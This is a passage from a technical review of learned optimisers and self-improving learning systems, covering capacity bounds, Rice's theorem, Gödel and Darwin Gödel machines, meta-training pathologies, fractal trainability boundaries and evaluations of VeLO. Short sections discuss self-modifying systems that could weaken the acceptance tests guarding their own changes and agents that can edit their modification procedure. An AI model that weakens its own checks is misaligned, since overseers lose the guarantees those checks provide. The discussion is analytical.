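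Running one candidate on $4\times10^{14}$ tasks would take $4\times10^{23}$ operations, or almost 13 years on a chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second. A search has to compare many candidates, so the bound is correct but of no practical use.

The rows for finite spaces give much smaller bounds. They rely only on the fact that a family of $N$ optimisers has a pseudo-dimension of at most $\log_2 N$. For a network of 1,000 weights, a few million tasks are enough, which is a lot but not unthinkable. The bound for short programs is quite reasonable, since some 11,500 tasks, times $k$, are enough for about $10^{34}$ programs. The number of programs therefore does not prevent a guarantee about average performance, as long as their length is limited. *PhysicsGP*, which evolves programs to select events from particle-physics data, similarly shows that one can calculate a sensible VC dimension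 after limiting the size of the programs or the degree of the polynomials they compute. In its simplified language of additions, subtractions and multiplications, a program needs at least 53 nodes to have nine independent coefficients. With no limit on length, a program could contain a table of all the sample tasks, and no finite sample would be enough.

These bounds are consistent with the earlier example in which a single step size had infinite pseudo-dimension. The operations needed to compute the task's gradient count towards $t$, and a more winding border takes more of them. With one parameter, shattering 1,000 tasks requires $4(t+2) \ge 1{,}000$, so a run must take at least 248 operations. If the functions are unrestricted, $t$ can be arbitrarily large, so the bounds don't limit the pseudo-dimension. The bound also depends on which operations are permitted. It would fail if a program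 could compute a sine in one operation, because the sign of $\sin(\theta x)$, with $\theta$ as the only parameter, can produce any pattern of answers on any number of suitably chosen inputs.

Even with enough tasks, the guarantee covers only the average score on the sampled distribution. If every task in that distribution starts at $x_0 = 1$, the score does not reflect the four-unit network's divergence when it starts at $x_0 = 2$.

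### Systems that change how they learn

A search over optimisers usually doesn't change the kind of model they train. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies systems that can change their update rule, the set of models they choose from, their architecture or other parts of their own learning process. The paper examines when such a system keeps the standard guarantee of learning theory, PAC learnability. A set of models is PAC learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of training examples is enough to reach them, whatever distribution the examples come from.

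Their analysis centres on the reachable envelope, the union of all the model classes that a self-modifying system could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. Their main theorem is that the envelope is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. One of their examples is a system that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial and raises the degree whenever this improves its results on the data at hand. The envelope stays learnable if the degree has a fixed maximum, but otherwise its VC dimension can grow without limit. Limiting the VC dimension of each class separately does not guarantee that the envelope is learnable, because a class with a single classifier has VC dimension 0, yet a union of such classes can contain every possible classifier.

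The proof takes the textbook upper and lower bounds for a fixed class and applies them to the envelope. Wang and colleagues say they are applying classical theory to a new object. The choice of object is the useful part, since one could easily check only the class the system ends up with.

They also propose a rule for accepting changes, which they call Two-Gate. A change must keep the system inside an envelope, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most $K$. It must also lower the error on separate validation data by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$, where $\varepsilon_V$ bounds the gap between validation error $\hat R_V$ and true error $R$ for every model in the envelope. Then

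$$R(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat R_V(h_{\text{new}}) + \varepsilon_V \le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}}) - \varepsilon_V - \tau \le R(h_{\text{old}}) - \tau ,$$

so every accepted change lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. If the error starts at 30%, the best model in the envelope has 10% and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, the system can accept at most ten changes.

The rule can be very strict. The gap $\varepsilon_V$ is of order $\sqrt{K/n}$ for $n$ validation examples. With a constant of 1, $K = 1{,}000$ and $n = 100{,}000$, a change has to cut the error by more than 20 percentage points. With the same constant, once $K$ exceeds a quarter of $n$, the required cut is over 100 points, so no change can pass. The guarantee also depends on the system being unable to weaken the two gates, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem of preventing that.

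The case closest to learned optimisers is a system that changes only its update rule. Wang and colleagues find that if the model class has infinite VC dimension, no choice of update rule can restore the guarantee. If the dimension is finite and training still finds the model with the lowest training error, the guarantee still holds after the update rule changes. With a learned optimiser, it is uncertain whether training will find that model. Even if it does not, in a class of finite VC dimension with enough data, every model's training error is close to its true error. This includes models produced by a bad optimiser, so a failure to train shows up in the training error.

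For update rules that do not reach the minimum, Wang and colleagues prove a bound based on the sum $M$ of all step sizes. It applies to projected variants of stochastic gradient descent. On average the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most

$$\frac{2LG}{m}\,M e^{\beta M},$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples and $L$, $G$ and $\beta$ limit how fast the loss and its gradient can change. With these three constants equal to 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.003 for $M = 2$. For $M = 10$, which is 100 steps of size 0.1, it is 44, although the loss itself cannot exceed 1. The theorem also requires that replacing one training example leave the step sizes unchanged. Adam fails this requirement, since its effective step size depends on the gradients, and so does a neural optimiser that computes its steps from them.

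### What Rice's theorem rules out

Any property that was neither built in nor scored has to be checked in the optimiser that the search returned. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a general procedure for checking what programs compute, though not necessarily a check of one particular optimiser. If some programs have a property that depends on what they compute, rather than on how their text looks, and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

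No procedure can decide for every optimiser whether it converges. Given any program $P$, we can build an optimiser that simulates one more instruction of $P$ at each step of inner training. The optimiser takes the gradient descent step $0.4\,g$ while $P$ is running, and moves uphill by $g$ at every step after $P$ stops. On the quadratic with curvature 1, starting from $x_0 = 1$, this optimiser converges exactly when $P$ runs for ever. A procedure that could decide convergence for every optimiser could therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

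The theorem rules out one procedure that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program converges, such as gradient descent with step size 0.4. The theorem also does not apply to restricted languages. For rules of the form $s\,g$, one can check whether $0 < sa < 2$, and for the learned matrices of Harrison and colleagues, one can compute eigenvalues. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" is also possible, and a search could discard the optimisers for which it returns that result.

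Questions about a limited running time are also decidable. Running an optimiser for 1,000 steps shows whether its loss on a given task is below 0.01 at that point. Some claims about infinitely many tasks are decidable in principle too. For a rule made of ReLU units, the claim that ten steps bring the loss below 0.01 for every curvature between 1 and 4 and every start between −1 and 1 can be written as a finite set of polynomial inequalities. Alfred Tarski's method can decide any such claim, but the computation required rises steeply with the size of the network and the number of steps.

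Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, similarly argues that the infinite domains in Rice's theorem are irrelevant to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Practical neural optimisers have a fixed size and finite memory, and they run for a limited number of steps, so Rice's theorem explains little about why they are hard to analyse. They are hard to analyse because the checks that would settle a question take too much computation, and nobody has found a shorter argument.

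### Proof and testing in self-modifying programs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and its utility function, which measures expected future success. The searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine rewrites itself, and the rewrite may replace the searcher too.

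If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it can keep searching and might find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also covers those later rewrites, and Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal in this sense. Some proofs may be easy. For example, to justify making a subroutine twice as fast, the machine only has to show that the gain outweighs the short time the change takes, without calculating expected utility.

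The guarantee holds only if the axioms describe the environment correctly, and the machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful within its time and memory. The search is also extremely slow at first. It tries programs that generate proofs, and its running time is at most, up to a constant factor, the time the right program needs divided by the probability the search assigns to that program. With 50 possible instructions, a proof-generating program of 20 instructions has a probability of about $10^{-34}$, so this bound allows a slowdown by a factor of about $10^{34}$. Schmidhuber hopes that the machine will find faster ways to search, but it first has to prove that they are useful.

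In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the proofs with tests. Their system is a coding agent, made up of a language model and the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent edits this code, while the language model stays fixed. The search therefore covers programs that surround a trained model, not optimisers, but judging whether a change is good is the same problem. The system started with one agent and produced a new one in each of 80 rounds. It tested each new agent on programming problems and kept all those that could still edit code. Agents with high scores and few descendants were more likely to be chosen as the parent of the next version, but every agent it kept had some chance.

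The share of solved problems rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a sample of SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search. Zhang and colleagues then ran the best agent on all of Polyglot, and it solved 30.7%. The original agent scored almost the same on both sets, 14.0% and 14.2%, so the 50 exercises do not seem unusually easy. With so few exercises, chance typically moves a score by six or seven percentage points, and choosing the best of many agents favours those whose scores chance has raised. More than half of the improvement remained on the full set, and the rest is about as large as one would expect from selection on a small sample.

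Zhang and colleagues also tested the final agents on problems not used in the search. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice as many as the original agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, a smaller gain over the original's 20.0%. The improvements also held with a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of a 200-problem sample, against 19.0% for the original. These tests support the claim that the agents became better at programming in general, but they provide no evidence about other properties. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks miss qualities such as safety and robustness, repeated self-modification could amplify the resulting problems. They report no sign of harmful behaviour in their agents.

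Later systems still rely on testing but leave less of their design fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which approximates the Gödel machine by using the productivity of whole family lines of agents to guide its search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications. Wang and colleagues' worry that a system could weaken its own gates then becomes a practical concern, unless the system cannot change the tests.

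A proof does not help if it concerns the wrong quantity. Wang and colleagues' systems, like the Gödel machine, change themselves only after proving that the change raises their utility. But this utility depends on finite evidence, and if it also rewards greater capacity, a series of proven improvements can take the system to an envelope of infinite VC dimension. The assumption is artificial, since few people would reward capacity for its own sake, but the example shows that the guarantee covers only what was proved.

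### Large networks generalise without useful bounds

Large neural networks often do well on new data, even though their classical bounds are just as useless as the $4\times10^{12}$ above. One could therefore object to the capacity argument that such bounds should not count against neural optimisers either. Wang and colleagues agree that deep learning often succeeds far beyond what worst-case bounds predict. They attribute this to the way training favours some solutions over others, to well-chosen architectures and to benign structure in the data.

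The objection is right about average performance. The bounds have to hold for every possible distribution, so a useless bound means only that this kind of argument can't rule out a bad result on some distribution, not that a bad result is likely on the distribution at hand. There is also evidence that search results can generalise. The LSTM optimiser of Andrychowicz and colleagues kept its lead when they doubled the size of the model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements carried over to a benchmark it had never used. Testing a single optimiser on fresh tasks can also give a much tighter estimate of its average performance, because the size of the search space no longer matters.

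Wang and colleagues reply that a system which keeps enlarging its own model class differs from one large network with a fixed class, because it can go on accepting changes that look good on limited data until no distribution-free guarantee remains. They are right about the guarantee, but they present no experiment in which a system's actual performance deteriorates for this reason.

The objection does not help with worst-case guarantees. Image classifiers that are right on nearly all new photographs can still fail when someone deliberately alters a few pixels, so good average performance does not rule out failures on nearby inputs. The four-unit network above is an extreme case, because it succeeds on all its training tasks but diverges when the starting point is doubled. Ruling out such behaviour requires either a property shared by the whole search space or a proof about the particular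 rule.

Still, a missing proof is not evidence that an optimiser behaves erratically. The single-unit rule $\tanh(0.4\,g)$ never takes a longer step than gradient descent with step size 0.4. On any quadratic with curvature $a$ up to 5, its step therefore lies between 0 and $2g/a$, so it converges from every starting point, and it would do so even if nobody had proved it. A search over small networks could return this rule or the one that diverges when started at 2, and knowing only that the result is a small network gives no reason to expect either.

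## Why the outcome of meta-training is hard to predict

The rule a search finds depends on how meta-training moves through the search space. Researchers usually train neural optimisers by following the gradient of the meta-objective. With long unrolls, this gradient can become extremely large or small, and with short unrolls, it leads towards different optimisers than long unrolls would.

### Differentiating through an unroll

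The meta-gradient is the derivative of the meta-objective with respect to the optimiser's settings $\theta$. Changing $\theta$ changes every step of a run, and each changed step moves the point from which all later steps start. Let $z_t$ stand for everything one step passes on to the next, namely the parameters $x_t$ and the stored state $h_t$, and write a step as $z_{t+1} = F(z_t;\theta)$. The chain rule gives

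$$\frac{dz_{t+1}}{d\theta} = J_t\,\frac{dz_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}(z_t), \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_t}.$$

The Jacobian matrix $J_t$ describes how a small change in the state before step $t$ affects the state after it. Applying the rule from the first step to the last gives

$$\frac{dz_T}{d\theta} = \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} J_{T-1}J_{T-2}\cdots J_{i+1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}(z_i).$$

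Each term is the direct effect of $\theta$ at step $i$, multiplied by the Jacobian of each later step. For gradient descent, $J_t = I - sH_t$, where $H_t$ is the matrix of curvatures at $x_t$. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, derive the formula for this case and point out that the product can grow exponentially with $T$.

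On the one-parameter quadratic, every Jacobian is the number $1-sa$. The final position is $x_T = (1-sa)^T x_0$, and its derivative with respect to the step size is

$$\frac{dx_T}{ds} = -aT(1-sa)^{T-1}x_0 .$$

For $T = 100$, the power is about $7\times10^7$ in magnitude when $sa = 2.2$ and about $10^{-30}$ when $sa = 0.5$. The final loss depends on the square of $x_T$, so its derivative is even more extreme. With $a = 1$ and $x_0 = 1$, the derivative is about $6\times10^{17}$ at $s = 2.2$ and about $-10^{-58}$ at $s = 0.5$. With a meta-learning rate of 0.01, one gradient step from $s = 2.2$ would change $s$ to about $-6\times10^{15}$. A step from $s = 0.5$ would leave $s$ unchanged in ordinary computer arithmetic, even though the best value, 1, is nearby.

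### Learning one step size with a guarantee

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach* that, for gradient descent on a quadratic with any number of parameters, the final loss is a strictly convex function of the step size $s$ with a single minimum. Bad local minima therefore don't cause the difficulty here. But the derivative of the final loss is exponentially small in $T$ when $s$ is below $2/L$, where $L$ is the largest curvature, and exponentially large when $s$ is above it.

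They solve this by using $\frac1T\log f(x_T)$ as the meta-objective. With one parameter, this equals $2\log|1-sa|$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $s$, so its derivative is $-2a/(1-sa)$. With $a = 1$, the derivative is $-4$ at $s = 0.5$ and about 1.7 at $s = 2.2$, regardless of the unroll length. It still grows without bound near $s = 1/a$, where a single step reaches the minimum and the loss is zero. This cannot happen when the quadratic has at least two different curvatures and the starting point has a component along both the steepest and the shallowest direction. Under these conditions, Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the derivative that doesn't depend on $T$. They also prove that gradient descent on $s$, with a meta-step size of $1/\sqrt k$ at the $k$-th update, converges to the best step size.

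Standard software can still fail on this objective. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the logarithm by dividing the derivative of the loss by the loss. In the example with $s = 0.5$ and $T = 100$, both numbers are too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer divides zero by zero. Wang and colleagues avoid this by cancelling a common factor by hand. On a quadratic with 20 parameters and an unroll of 80 steps, their step size converged within 300 meta-updates. With ordinary automatic differentiation, it often stayed at its initial value because the computed gradient was undefined. They do not settle how to extend the fix to neural optimisers.

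The choice of data for the meta-objective also affects which step size is selected. In a second set of theorems, each task is to recover $d$ unknown coefficients from $n$ examples with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If $n$ is between $d/4$ and $3d/4$ and the noise is large, scoring inner training by its own training loss selects a large step size that fits the noise. On new tasks, the squared error of the coefficients is then at least a constant times $\sigma^2$. Scoring by loss on separate validation examples instead selects a step size of order $1/T$, so inner training picks up some signal before the noise dominates. With many more examples than coefficients, the training loss works too, and the error comes within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of $d\sigma^2/n$, which Wang and colleagues describe as optimal.

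The same pattern appeared with a neural optimiser that trained classifiers of handwritten digits. With 1,000 examples and 20% label noise, the optimiser that was scored on validation data reached clearly higher test accuracy. There was no significant difference with the full, clean dataset.

### Short unrolls favour small steps

An unroll of a few steps keeps the product of Jacobians short. Researchers also use truncated backpropagation, which divides a long run into segments and differentiates within each one as if its starting state were fixed. Both approaches ignore a step's much later effects on the loss. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, show that ignoring these effects biases the search towards small step sizes. They analyse a noisy quadratic, in which the curvature is exact but the minimum's location fluctuates randomly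 from step to step, much as gradients do when each step uses a different small batch of data.

The effect appears with just two parameters, one steep and one shallow. The steep one has curvature 1 and starts at 1, and the shallow one has curvature 0.01 and starts at 10, so each contributes 0.5 to the loss. The gradient of the steep parameter is $x - c$, where $c$ is drawn anew from a standard normal distribution at each step, and the shallow parameter has no noise. With a step size of 1, the steep parameter jumps to the latest $c$ and never settles, while the shallow one shrinks by 1% per step.

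A greedy schedule chooses each step size to minimise the expected loss immediately afterwards. Its first step sizes are about 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average out the noise, and they eventually fall to about 0.02 or less. A patient schedule keeps the step size at 1 for 900 steps, then reduces it over 100 steps from 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/101. After 100 steps, the greedy schedule has the lower expected loss, 0.46 against 0.57, excluding the noise that no optimiser can remove. After 1,000 steps, the patient schedule's loss is 0.005, while the greedy schedule's is 0.34 and it has moved the shallow parameter only from 10 to about 8.

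Wu and colleagues compared schedules for step size and momentum on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 parameters. After 250 steps, the expected loss was 63.86 with the greedy schedule, 42.19 with the best fixed settings they found, and 4.25 with a schedule optimised for the whole run. They prove that without momentum, the greedy schedule is optimal if every direction has the same curvature and noise. Earlier work had shown that greedy choices are also optimal without noise, but only if the step size and momentum can change at every step. With one fixed step size, the horizon can matter even without noise. In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 4, a longer unroll led to a larger step size.

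Neural networks show the same bias. Wu and colleagues fitted a decaying learning-rate schedule to a small digit classifier, using unrolls of between 100 and 20,000 steps. The exponent that controls the decay differed by more than a factor of 100 between the shortest and longest unrolls. When they ran both schedules for 20,000 steps, the training loss was over 1,000 times higher with the schedule from the 100-step unroll. They also tried adjusting the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, but the rate soon fell so low that progress stalled. Using the same batch of data for all five steps removed the noise from the lookahead, but the learning rate became so large that training was unstable.

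Truncated backpropagation can move a good setting in the wrong direction. Metz and colleagues meta-trained Adam's learning rate for a small network on runs of 10,000 steps, starting close to the best value. Truncating to short segments lowered the learning rate and worsened the meta-objective, whereas segments of 1,000 or 10,000 steps raised the rate and improved the objective. The gradients pointed towards a much higher learning rate early in a run and a slightly lower one later. With short segments, their sum tended to point the opposite way from the true meta-gradient.

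### Smoothing the meta-objective

Longer unrolls reduce this bias but also make the meta-objective rougher. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with the loss $x^2(x-3)(x-4)$, which has one minimum at 0 and a deeper one near 3.6. Starting from $-1.2$, gradient descent with little momentum stops at 0. With somewhat more momentum it reaches the deeper minimum, and with still more it swings between the two before settling in one. The loss after a few steps varies smoothly with momentum, but after many steps it jumps almost vertically at the values where a run switches from one minimum to the other. They saw similar sensitivity in a two-layer network trained with Adam. With all randomness fixed, learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 led to drastically different networks after 40 steps.

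Their remedy is to minimise the average of the meta-objective over small random changes to $\theta$. Evolution strategies estimate the gradient of this average from losses alone. They draw a random perturbation $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$, run the optimiser with settings $\theta+\varepsilon$ and $\theta-\varepsilon$, and average

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma^2}\big(L(\theta+\varepsilon)-L(\theta-\varepsilon)\big)$$

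over many draws, where $L$ is the meta-objective. This estimate contains no product of Jacobians. Metz and colleagues also compute a second estimate by backpropagating through the perturbed runs. They combine the two, giving each a weight inversely proportional to its variance. Early in meta-training, the variance of the backpropagation estimate was about five orders of magnitude smaller than that of the other, but by the end it was about twenty orders larger.

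During meta-training, the unrolls grew gradually from 50 to 10,000 steps. The resulting neural optimiser, with about 1,000 weights, trained small image classifiers faster in wall-clock time than tuned versions of Adam, RMSprop and momentum, and reached a lower test loss. On most of 100 new tasks, it also beat an Adam variant with eight tuned settings. Using only one of the two estimates, or fixing the unroll length, made results worse or less reliable. Even with the full method, the optimiser's quality depended on the random initial values of its weights.

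Smoothing also changes which optimiser is best. With curvatures 1 and 4, a step size of 0.4 converges on both tasks because it is below the limit of 0.5. Metz and colleagues perturbed their network's weights with noise of standard deviation 0.1. If we add the same noise to the step size, about 16% of the perturbed values exceed 0.5 and diverge on the steeper task. A smaller step size therefore does better on the smoothed meta-objective.

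Ordinary evolution strategies need a complete run for every meta-update, and they become biased if they use only a segment. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, remove this bias by keeping many copies of inner training going and giving each copy a new perturbation in every segment. The loss in segment $k$ depends on all the perturbations so far, so they multiply it by their sum:

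$$\hat g = \frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_k (\varepsilon_1+\cdots+\varepsilon_k)\,L_k .$$

The truncated version multiplies $L_k$ by $\varepsilon_k$ alone, so it leaves out the effect of earlier perturbations on the segment's starting point. With runs of 10,000 steps and segments of 50, the persistent method allows 200 meta-updates per run instead of one.

Vicol and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased for the smoothed meta-objective, and for the original meta-objective if it is quadratic. The proof assumes $\theta$ stays constant during a run, but in practice $\theta$ changes after every segment, so the current state partly reflects older versions of the optimiser. Small meta-updates reduce this error. Two later estimators, ES-Single and noise-reuse evolution strategies, aim to lower the variance.

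### Fractal boundaries between success and failure

The jumps in the meta-objective can have structure at every scale anyone has examined. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped which hyperparameters make training succeed for a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights. In the baseline experiment, the network has tanh units and learns 272 random examples by gradient descent, usually for 500 steps. The two axes are the learning rates of the two layers. Each image is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 runs, all with the same data and initial weights. A sequence of about 50 images zooms in on the boundary between success and divergence, doubling the magnification each time.

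New detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude. Sohl-Dickstein found the same with ReLU units, with no nonlinearity, with random batches of 16 examples and with a single example. The result also held when one axis was the mean of the initial weights and the other a learning rate shared by both layers.

The fractal dimension $D$ measures how quickly a boundary shows more detail at finer scales. If we halve the width of the grid cells, the boundary passes through about $2^D$ times as many cells. A smooth curve has $D = 1$ and a filled area has $D = 2$, and Sohl-Dickstein's dimensions range from 1.17 to 1.98. The outcome is uncertain in cells that contain the boundary, and the share of such cells scales as the cell width to the power $2-D$. Specifying the learning rates ten times more precisely therefore reduces the uncertain share by a factor of ten when $D = 1$ and by a factor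 of about 7 when $D = 1.17$, but by less than 5% when $D = 1.98$.

A neural network isn't necessary for this. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, ran gradient descent on a quadratic with a small ripple,

$$f(x) = x^2 + \epsilon\cos(2\pi x/\lambda),$$

for 1,000 steps from $x = 1$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the boundary between step sizes that diverge and those that do not has dimension 0.996. Since there is only one step size, the maximum is 1 and a finite set of boundary points would have dimension 0.

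Liu shows by rescaling that the boundary's dimension should depend only on $\epsilon/\lambda^2$, provided the starting point matters little. In the experiments, the dimension rises from zero close to $\epsilon/\lambda^2 = 1/(2\pi^2)$, the value above which the function is no longer convex. At $\lambda = 0.1$, this is a ripple of height 0.0005. When the function is non-convex, a slight change in the step size can move the next point to where the gradient is very different, and later steps can amplify the difference. Liu counted a run as divergent if its losses summed to more than $10^{16}$. This could misclassify runs that diverge slowly, but limits between $10^{12}$ and $10^{20}$ gave the same dimension.

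*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) reports a small test on a language model. The model was a decoder-only transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, but with only 95,973 parameters. Torkamandi trained it with Adam to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, varying one learning rate for the attention layers and another for everything else, and found a stable region surrounded by an irregular border. The border's estimated dimension ranges from 1.54 to 1.98, depending on the region. A run counted as converged only if its loss ended below 40% of the initial value and it met two further conditions, so the border separates good training from both poor training and divergence.

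These results matter for meta-training because, as Sohl-Dickstein notes, the best hyperparameters typically lie near the edge of instability. A search that minimises the loss therefore moves towards the region where the gradient is least informative about nearby settings. Two searches that differ only in their random numbers may then end at different optimisers. Smoothing helps because it averages over detail finer than the perturbations and gives settings close to the edge a worse score.

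The average performance of a step size can still be estimated when the boundary is fractal. Sharma's sampling bounds for polynomial losses show that an average over many tasks can be reliable even when the outcome on each task is sensitive to tiny changes in the step size.

The experiments also provide little evidence about settings far from the boundary. Sohl-Dickstein chose the regions to examine by hand and saw fractal structure only at the boundary. Even some parts of the boundary are smooth. For instance, if the first layer's learning rate is very small, only the second layer trains, which is a linear regression with a known formula. All three studies varied hyperparameters, not the weights of a neural optimiser. Metz and colleagues plotted the meta-objective along slices through the space of such weights and found that it became more jagged as unrolls grew longer, but they did not measure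 a fractal dimension.

### Spending more of meta-training on later steps

Even with an unbiased gradient estimate, meta-training can give too little weight to the later part of a run. Standard methods restart every task from random initial parameters, so they spend much of their computation on early steps that the optimiser already handles well. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues introduced ELO (efficient long-horizon learning) to shift computation to later steps. After each unroll, ELO saves the state with the lowest loss, the last good point before the run diverged or stalled. The next unroll resumes from that state with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts afresh. Each unroll lasts at most 2,000 steps, but repeated resumption can make a run much longer. When the resume probability was raised from 0.1 to 0.9 in tests, the furthest step reached rose from 5,153 to 91,221.

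Resuming alone made meta-training unstable, because an untrained optimiser makes errors that accumulate over long runs. ELO therefore begins by imitating a hand-designed expert, either Adam or Muon. Each inner step mixes the expert's update with the neural optimiser's, and the meta-objective mixes an imitation score with the task loss. The expert's share falls steadily from one to zero, leaving only the task loss by the end. The imitation score treats the direction and size of an update separately, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively gave the best results.

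ELO estimates its gradients with persistent evolution strategies in segments of 50 steps. Huang and colleagues argue that these estimates stay unbiased when training resumes from a saved state, if the method also saves the accumulated perturbations. Their argument, like the original proof, assumes that $\theta$ is constant, but a saved state comes from earlier versions of the optimiser. They keep only one saved state at a time, partly to limit this problem.

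They applied ELO to a small network with 39 inputs per parameter and to Celo2, a neural optimiser that also orthogonalises its updates to weight matrices. On one H100 graphics processor, meta-training took about 4.4 hours for the small network and 6.4 hours for Celo2, which was 36% and 24% longer, respectively, than the standard procedure with the same number of meta-updates. The table gives the accuracy of a convolutional network and a vision transformer trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

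| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| 39-input network, standard meta-training | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| 39-input network, ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2, standard meta-training | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2, ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The improvement is very large for the simpler network but about half a percentage point or less for Celo2. The neural optimisers did best with stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) than AdamW did, so Huang and colleagues tuned the augmentation separately for each method. The large differences between rows with the same architecture show how much the meta-training procedure matters, although both the longer runs and the imitation of an expert contribute to them.

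The resume probability was hard to choose because the best value differed between tasks. On a test task with small ImageNet pictures, 0.1 gave the lowest loss, but larger values worked better for training a language model with 124 million parameters. Huang and colleagues chose 0.8 because of its result on the language model. Their best optimiser beat Muon on two models, including this one, so the comparison with Muon is not fully independent of the tuning.

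## How neural optimisers behave on tasks unlike their training tasks

Sampling bounds cover a new task only if it comes from the distribution used in meta-training, but people who train models usually want an optimiser for larger models and longer runs than were practical in meta-training. Researchers call success on such tasks meta-generalisation. No bound covers it, so the evidence comes from experiments.

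### VeLO

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months (months of work by one of Google's machine-learning chips) to meta-train *VeLO*, a single general-purpose optimiser. This was about a hundred times the compute of their previous attempt. VeLO updates each parameter with a tiny network that has two hidden layers of four units. An LSTM with 512 units generates this network's weights separately for each weight matrix in the model. To save compute, the LSTM runs once per matrix rather than once per parameter. Its inputs include summary statistics of the matrix and its gradients, the training loss, and the fraction of the run completed. Users don't choose a learning rate, but they have to state the number of training steps in advance.

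The meta-training tasks included image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and other learned optimisers, with randomly chosen sizes, activation functions and datasets. The meta-objective was the training loss at the end of a complete run, and evolution strategies estimated its gradient.

The first test was VeLOdrome, a set of 83 tasks that each take under an hour on one chip and resemble the meta-training tasks. Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with Adam at the best of 15 learning rates. On about half the tasks, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to match VeLO's final loss, and on 14% it needed more than 16 times as many. VeLO, run once per task, also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam, on over 85% of the tasks.

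VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam settings on five of six larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks. The exception was a graph network, which learns from data such as molecules. VeLO also did well on types of model absent from meta-training, including object detectors and networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes.

The same paper reports several failures:

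- **Model size.** VeLO fell behind tuned Adam on vision transformers with about 300 million and 650 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters it was unstable and did worse than an untuned baseline, even though it processed four times as much data per step. Few of the meta-training tasks had even 25 million parameters.
- **Growing activations.** Many runs on a language model with 100 million parameters diverged because the activations grew without limit. A small weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, fixed this but gave users a setting to tune.
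- **Run length.** On a graph network that predicts properties of materials, VeLO was far better than the tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps. With 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than the baseline and also worse than in its own shorter runs. Meta-training had included runs of up to 200,000 steps.
- **Continued training.** VeLO always started from random parameters in meta-training. When Metz and colleagues simply let it run past the stated number of steps, the result was the worst of all the options they tried in 52% of 620 tests.
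- **Reinforcement learning.** With one of two training methods, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still. With the other it learned to walk, but earned much less reward than with Adam.

Some of these failures are unsurprising, since meta-training included no reinforcement learning and hardly any large models. The failure on long runs is more surprising, because it appeared at about the longest run length used in meta-training.

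### An independent evaluation

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* on four MLCommons tasks: image classification, medical imaging, advertisement click prediction, and a graph network. They compared it with five hand-designed optimisers at default settings. For each task, they based a target on the best results after three quarters of a time limit and measured how long each optimiser took to reach it.

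Adam reached all four training targets within the time limit, while VeLO reached only the one for the graph network. VeLO's slower steps, which took about 39% longer on the advertising task, don't explain the result, because its training score was no better when Rezk and colleagues counted steps instead of seconds. The position of the targets could put VeLO at a disadvantage, since it tends to lower the loss sharply just before the end of a run. But this can't be the whole explanation, because VeLO finished the image task with 97.4% training accuracy, below the target of 98.7%.

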